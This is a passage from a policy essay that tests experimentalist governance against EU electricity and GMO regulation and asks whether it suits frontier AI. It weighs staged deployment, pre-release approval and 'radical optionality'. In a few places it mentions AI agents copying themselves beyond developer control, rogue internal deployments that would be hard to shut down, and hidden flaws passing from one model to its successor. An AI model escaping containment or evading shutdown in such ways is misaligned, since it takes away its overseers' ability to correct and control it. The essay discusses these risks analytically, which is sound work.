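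The theory requires polyarchy because an actor that can impose its own solution does not have to consider anyone else's. Zeitlin and Rangoni (2021) add two conditions in *United in Diversity*. Local units must be diverse enough that a uniform rule would be hard to adopt and enforce. They must also depend on each other enough to want joint solutions, but not so much that none can experiment alone.

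De Burca and colleagues offer four hypotheses about when experimentalism will thrive in world politics:

1. Governments cannot write a comprehensive set of rules and effectively monitor compliance with them.
2. Disagreement over basic principles does not paralyse governments.
3. Civil society groups help to set the agenda or solve problems.
4. Key actors are willing to cooperate, or a penalty default can be used against those that are not.

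De Burca and colleagues present these conditions as starting points for research and do not test them. The first two require participants to agree enough to begin, but not so much that they could simply write the rules. De Burca and colleagues call this the "Goldilocks Zone".

Their warning about irreversible mistakes is part of the second hypothesis. They expect experimentalism to struggle when there is substantial conflict over who gains and who loses, when penalty defaults are unavailable or ineffective, and when a poor response could do serious and irreversible harm. They join these circumstances with "and", so the warning strictly applies only when all three are present. They do not say whether irreversibility alone would be enough, or why it matters. It probably matters because the cycle corrects mistakes after people make them, which is of little use when a mistake can't be corrected.

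### How the conditions fared in European electricity

The best evidence on whether uncertainty and polyarchy matter comes from EU regulation, much of it from the political scientist Bernardo Rangoni. His *Architecture and policymaking* (2017) separates an institution's design from how its members actually make decisions. He finds that people can use the same EU energy procedures in a more experimentalist or a more hierarchical way. Which way they use them depends on strategic uncertainty and on what he calls de facto polyarchy, meaning that no actor can get its way in practice, whatever its formal powers. He suggests that together they might be sufficient for experimentalist policy-making.

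Mathieu and Rangoni (2019), in *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European Union electricity and telecommunications regulation*, compared two sectors that scholars often consider similar. They used process tracing, reconstructing the sequence of decisions to check whether a supposed cause was at work. They attribute differences in the degree of experimentalism, both between the sectors and over time, to the same two conditions. However, a few sectors within one political system are a small sample. Uncertainty is also hard to measure independently, because an investigator who finds officials deliberating openly may simply infer that they were uncertain.

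The AI Office could likewise run its taskforce of signatories as a real peer review one year and use it to announce decisions the next, without changing the taskforce's terms of reference.

#### Does success use up the uncertainty?

If experimentalism helps regulators learn what works, it may remove the uncertainty that made it useful. Eberlein drew roughly this conclusion from his research on the electricity forum. He argued that experimentalist methods mattered most when the market was new, and mattered less as regulators understood the technical problems better and conflicts over money became more visible.

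Rangoni and Zeitlin tested his conclusion by following electricity regulation up to 2019, using policy documents and 25 interviews with regulators, grid operators, energy traders and others. Their clearest example concerns the limited capacity of power lines between countries. In the late 1990s most countries distributed this capacity administratively, for example to whoever applied first. The forum's members compared this with auctions then being set up on the French-Spanish border, and agreed to adopt auctions. Even the German government and companies, which had resisted the idea, came to accept it.

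The next question was whether to auction the capacity separately from the electricity or together with it. Most countries and companies preferred separate auctions, which were simpler. After regional trials, the association of electricity producers publicly reversed its position, and most regions moved towards joint auctions. Participants then had to decide how to connect the regions' auctions. Germany favoured a loose link that left national exchanges to calculate prices. A German-Danish attempt at this twice failed to launch, then produced results that made no economic sense when it did run. In 2009 an expert group instead chose a single algorithm for all markets. The EU's energy regulators' agency estimates that it brings benefits of about €1 billion a year.

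Each time the participants answered a question, a more detailed one arose, and they provided for further monitoring and review. Rangoni and Zeitlin conclude that their evidence strengthens the view that experimentalism sustains itself and weakens the view that it makes itself unnecessary. They acknowledge that evidence from one sector cannot prove this in general.

Some of Rangoni and Zeitlin's evidence is also weaker than the story of the auctions. They treat provisions for review as a sign that policy-makers did not believe they had found a final answer, but legislators often include such provisions routinely. The regulators' agency recommended new rules on payments for cross-border flows in 2013, but the Commission had still not adopted them when Rangoni and Zeitlin wrote, and nobody had amended the newer technical codes. Zeitlin is also one of the theory's founders. The estimate of €1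 billion does not compare the experimentalist process with what a competent central regulator might have chosen.

The German-Danish failure was useful because people could see that the results were absurd and choose another method. A developer whose safeguard fails may not notice the failure and may not be able to reverse its effects.

### The disappointing case of genetically modified crops

The EU has regulated genetically modified crops with much less success. A company that wants to sell seeds for such a crop needs approval, which involves a scientific risk assessment and a vote by member states. If neither side wins the required majority, as has been the case for years, the Commission decides. In 2015 the EU let governments ban the cultivation of approved crops in their own countries. This could have made opponents more willing to let other countries grow them.

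*EU Regulation of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)* (Dąbrowska-Kłosińska, 2022) examined how six countries applied the reform and how member states voted afterwards. Voting records up to mid-2021 showed no change in the deadlock. Governments that had banned cultivation at home could still vote on whether other countries could grow the crops, and ministries still told their officials how to vote. Spain was the only country still growing a genetically modified crop, a type of maize.

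Several of the institutions that experimentalists recommend already existed. National officials and experts met in committees and networks, exchanged information and learned from each other's approaches. But Dąbrowska-Kłosińska found that they did not use these opportunities to solve problems by argument. Governments disagreed about how much risk was acceptable and whether the crops were worth having, and some of their objections were ethical or cultural. Comparing results can help people work out how to reach a shared goal, but it is much less useful when they disagree about the goal. Only one country was growing the crops, so there was also little recent experience to compare.

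The study covers one policy and cannot separate the effect of this conflict from that of a badly designed reform. Dąbrowska-Kłosińska blames both. She would prefer to return decisions about cultivation to individual countries and then review their experience jointly, which would mean more experimentalism. She may be right, but her proposal shows why the theory is hard to test. No result can count against experimentalism if supporters credit it with a success and attribute each failure to too little of it.

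### What the critics ask

Börzel asked whether experimentalism was a distinct concept, how common it was in the EU, how it affected policy, and whether it made the EU more or less democratic. Later research partly answers the first question. Rangoni proposes indicators for telling experimentalist from hierarchical decisions and finds both in the same sector, so the concept does not cover everything the EU does. But in a later book, *Experimentalist governance from architectures to outcomes*, he finds that the shadow of hierarchy and penalty defaults typically work in combination, so the two are harder to separate in practice than in Sabel and Zeitlin's theory.

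Scholars still disagree about how common experimentalism is. According to a review of *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, a collection that Zeitlin edited, they disagree even about the EU, where most of the theory's cases come from.

The question about policy outcomes is the most important for AI and has the weakest answer. Process tracing can show that officials changed their minds after a comparison, but it rarely shows that people were safer or better off than they would have been under another method. For example, the EU's cohesion policy, which funds development in poorer regions, formally resembles an experimentalist regime, yet people still argue about whether it adds any value. *An institutionalist view on experimentalist governance* argues that the link from such structures to policy learning is "highly precarious".

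In *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, Fossum (2012) accepts that the concept is useful for understanding complex political systems, but objects that nobody can judge its contribution to democracy without paying more attention to representation. The objection also applies to AI, because developers, evaluators and regulators might become much better at testing models without giving the public any more say in how much risk to accept.

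### Who admits to not knowing?

None of these authors tested the conditions on frontier AI, so this section is an interpretation. Strategic uncertainty is the easiest condition to find. Anthropic admitted to it when explaining why it was dropping its commitment to pause. European and Californian rules let developers choose their own thresholds, which makes sense only if officials do not know where the thresholds should be.

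A written admission of uncertainty is not enough, however, since the poverty programme also had the right procedures on paper. People who are really uncertain look for evidence that could prove them wrong and change their plans if they find it. By this standard the record is mixed. Developers pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, but when OpenAI and the EU Code's drafters reached different conclusions about persuasion, nobody arranged for them to compare their reasons.

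Frontier AI also involves uncertainty that trials may not resolve, which was mostly not a problem in electricity. A trial in electricity usually gave a clear answer within a few years, but a trial in AI may show that a safeguard stops today's attackers without showing whether it will work for next year's models. Experimentalism can help only with uncertainty that experience can reduce, and the theory does not distinguish this kind from others. Experimentalism is therefore better suited to questions such as how to monitor agents than to whether a far more capable model would remain under human control.

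### Is power spread widely enough?

Frontier AI is a polyarchy in the broad sense that no single developer can make the others adopt its methods and no government controls all of them. The European Commission can restrict sales in Europe but not research in California or China. The US government has more influence than the Commission over American companies, but not over Chinese ones.

Frontier AI companies compete with each other, but power looks less evenly distributed from a reviewer's position. METR needs a company's permission to see its internal models, so their relationship is unequal. Rangoni argues that actors can impose their views despite legal limits on their authority if they already have the knowledge and powerful allies. Frontier developers know more about their models than anyone else, and several have close ties to their governments, so they may have more control over a formally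 balanced regime than its rules suggest.

The spread of power among developers could also disappear. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research. If one company gained enough from this to pull far ahead, it would have little to learn from its rivals and less reason to justify itself to them. The rivals could still catch up, since new methods in AI have often spread quickly. But polyarchy among developers depends on the state of the technology, so governments cannot assume that a regime designed for a dozen comparable developers will suit the industry a few years later.

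### How sharp is the race?

The electricity case shows that experimentalism can survive serious conflicts over money. New power lines between countries had consequences worth billions of euros, and companies that owned both lines and power stations could lose from foreign competition. But if national regulators could not agree on how to divide the cost of a power line, the EU agency could decide for them. Frontier AI has no authority that can settle a comparable dispute among developers in different countries.

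Time pressure also sharpens the conflict between developers, as Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause show. If every month of delay might be decisive, a developer will do as little peer review as possible. Amodei's rivals supported his call for a joint slowdown, which suggests that they see the race as a shared problem, but their support committed them to little while nobody had agreed on terms.

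The dispute over genetically modified crops shows that disagreement over goals may damage an experimentalist regime more than competition does. Developers and governments share a thin consensus on avoiding an AI catastrophe. But some campaigners and researchers reject continuing to build more capable models while learning how to make them safe. Comparing monitoring systems will not persuade someone who thinks nobody should build AI that can improve itself. Such a regime could proceed without these critics only while they remained too weak to block it.

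### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The Montreal Protocol, the theory's best example, addressed a problem in which early mistakes could be corrected. Damage to the ozone layer accumulated over years, and the layer could recover once emissions fell. The parties could therefore begin with incomplete controls and tighten them later. If their first targets were too weak, the layer would recover more slowly.

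Developers can correct many AI mistakes. They can fix a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, or restore an earlier version if a new one proves worse. Other mistakes are harder to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief steals them, the developer cannot recall the copies. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, withdrawing the model afterwards will not undo that help. An AI agent that copied itself to computers outside its developer's control could also be difficult to remove, though no such case has yet shown how difficult.

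Withdrawing a model can become impractical even where it is technically easy. If hospitals and banks have rebuilt their work around the model, switching it off will itself do harm, and officials may hesitate to order a shutdown.

#### Why irreversible harm does not always rule the method out

Rangoni and Zeitlin include nuclear power, aviation, and offshore oil and gas among the fields where researchers have found experimentalist regulation. Airlines and regulators learn a great deal from plane crashes and near misses, even though nobody can undo a crash. So irreversible harm to victims does not by itself make experimentalism unsuitable.

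These industries have some advantages, however. Even a terrible crash leaves other aircraft intact, and investigators can apply the lessons to later flights. Near misses are common enough to study. Regulators can ground an aircraft or shut a reactor, so their penalty defaults are credible. This pattern fits the strict reading of De Burca and colleagues' warning, since the harm is irreversible but the other two circumstances are largely absent or under control.

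Most harms from frontier AI would probably be bad but limited, like accidents in these industries. In the difficult cases, a single failure could harm people everywhere before anyone learned from it. Zeitlin and Rangoni's condition on interdependence then fails, because a developer cannot experiment solely at its own risk.

Such failures also change the value of variety in safety methods. Suppose each of twelve developers needs a safeguard against the same disaster, and every available method has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. If all twelve use the same method, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. If each uses a different one and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one method is flawed is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46 per cent, which is roughly nine times higher. Variety therefore makes disaster more likely when a single failure is as bad as twelve.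 It is still valuable when a failure affects only the developer responsible, because the others can learn from it and the whole industry doesn't depend on one method.

The example does not show that everyone should adopt the first available method, because someone still has to find out which method is best. But that search should happen where a failure can be contained, and developers should not run twelve unproven methods on their most dangerous models.

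#### Staged deployment

Defenders of learning by experience reply that developers can keep early mistakes small by giving a new model to a few users, watching what happens and then expanding access. The table shows how well this works for a common fault, which causes one serious case a month per 10,000 users, and for a rare fault, which causes one per 100 million.

| Stage | Users | Expected cases a month, common fault | Expected cases a month, rare fault |
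|---|---|---|---|
| First testers | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Limited release | 100,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Full release | 100 million | 10,000 | 1 |

The developer would almost certainly see the common fault during a month of limited release, after about ten cases instead of 10,000. This is a large benefit, and it applies to most of the faults people encounter in practice. The rare fault has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing at that stage. It would probably appear within a month or two of full release, and if it were catastrophic, the earlier stages would have done little good.

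These figures also rest on the assumption that early users behave like later ones. A developer usually begins with customers it trusts, who are less likely to attempt a crime. Skilled attackers may also wait until a model is widely available before revealing what they can do with it. Staging still gives the developer time to improve its defences, but a first month with little misuse may be due more to the early users than to the model. Staging does not help when the developer publishes the weights, because the first release is final.

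#### Harm before release

Some harm can also happen before any customer uses a model, as it did in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. Thieves could steal a model during its development. If a developer used a model to design its successor, a hidden flaw could pass from one to the next before the public saw either.

The incidents so far are consistent with METR's conclusion that agents inside the companies could not have made a rogue deployment very hard to shut down. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare breach is known to have caused irreparable damage. These incidents show that the stages should not be counted from release, but they do not show that an irreversible disaster has become likely.

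Developers could also introduce a model in stages within their own organizations. A new model might first run in a sealed simulation, then do harmless internal work with few permissions, and handle security or AI research only after a separate review. Each stage would give people a chance to learn while the possible damage was still limited. The Hugging Face attack suggests that containment may fail, so developers would need to test the containment as well as the model. The stages would also slow down the internal work that developers have the strongest commercial reasons to speed up.

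#### Uniform rules that change over time

Zeitlin and Rangoni describe a simpler form of experimentalism for fields where units depend heavily on each other. Everyone follows much the same rules at any given time, but participants regularly compare how the rules have worked in different places and revise them accordingly. Under EU chemicals law, for example, all member states must accept the same list of authorised substances, but others can challenge the list and officials revise it. In banking, European and national supervisors apply increasingly detailed common methods while taking account of individual banks, and national supervisors can point out where a method fits badly.

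For frontier AI, this might mean a common minimum for preventing theft and containing agents, with scheduled revisions and a duty on developers to report where the minimum had failed. Developers could still use different methods above the minimum. This would produce less information, because comparing this year's rule with last year's is unreliable when the models have also changed. It would also require a body with authority to set the minimum, and no existing body has authority over every developer. But it would deal with irreversible mistakes better than the version of experimentalism in which every unit chooses its own route.

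### Approval before release

A more familiar response to irreversible harm is to forbid companies to sell a product until a public authority has approved it, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines in the United States. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell examined this option in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments and the government decides whether to grant a licence based at least partly on the results.

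Under approval regulation, a developer needs the reviewer's permission to sell a model, whereas in most of the arrangements described so far, the reviewer needs the developer's permission to look at it. The argument for approval regulation is strongest when approving a dangerous model would do much more harm than delaying a safe one. A regulator that wrongly delays a safe model can approve it later, but one that wrongly approves a dangerous model may be unable to reverse the damage. If a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, a review that causes the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

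Nobody knows how much a review would reduce that probability. Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically. A medicine is fairly stable, but developers keep changing a model and users connect it to other software. Drug regulators usually know which kinds of harm to look for, whereas some possible harms from AI are hard even to describe. A model may also harm people who don't use it, and many companies and users help determine how it behaves.

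The EU's approval system for genetically modified crops illustrates another danger of approval regulation. Governments disagreed about whether they wanted the crops, and they carried that dispute into the approval process, which did not resolve it. The European Medicines Agency has an easier task because almost everyone wants effective medicines and accepts clinical trials as evidence. Approval of AI models would probably need similar agreement about which tests count.

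Approval at the point of sale would also come too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use. A government could require approval before a developer trains a model or gives it sensitive internal work, but it would then have to decide with even less evidence. As a compromise, it could require approval only for a few steps that are hard to reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model above a certain capability.

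Carpenter and Ezell conclude that better testing and experience with other forms of regulation could overcome some of these problems. Approval and experimentalism are therefore partly compatible. Developers and evaluators could use peer review to find out which tests predict failures, and a regulator could later make those tests compulsory. The drawback is that this learning would take place before an approval system existed to stop an irreversible mistake.

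### Keeping options open

In 2026 the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock proposed "radical optionality". Like experimentalists, they start from the belief that governments cannot yet know which rules advanced AI will need. Under their approach, governments would invest heavily in information, expertise and legal authority now so that they can act when they find out, and would avoid committing too early to restrictive rules they might regret.

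A sound economic argument supports this. When a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on the way, being able to wait is valuable in itself. A government that bans a useful technology may lose the industry for good, and one that writes detailed rules around today's tests may struggle to repeal them. A government with trained inspectors and emergency powers can delay such decisions at less risk.

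The approach also requires less agreement than experimentalism does. People who expect disaster and people who expect enormous benefits can both want a government that understands what developers are doing, without first agreeing on a measure of safety. The deadlock over genetically modified crops suggests that this is a considerable advantage.

But a government's options also depend on what developers do in the meantime. If it waits while a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it can no longer keep that model from criminals. To preserve its own freedom to decide, it may therefore have to restrict some irreversible actions by others early. A government might also acquire strong powers and then never use them, because each new finding can be a reason to wait for the next. Or it might use them for purposes unrelated to safety.

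Experimentalism could supply some of what this approach lacks, since a government can become well informed without developers learning anything from each other. But a peer review that uncovers a serious danger achieves little if no public authority is ready to act within days. To combine the two, a government would have to say in advance which findings would lead it to use its emergency powers, and keep enough trained staff to recognise those findings.
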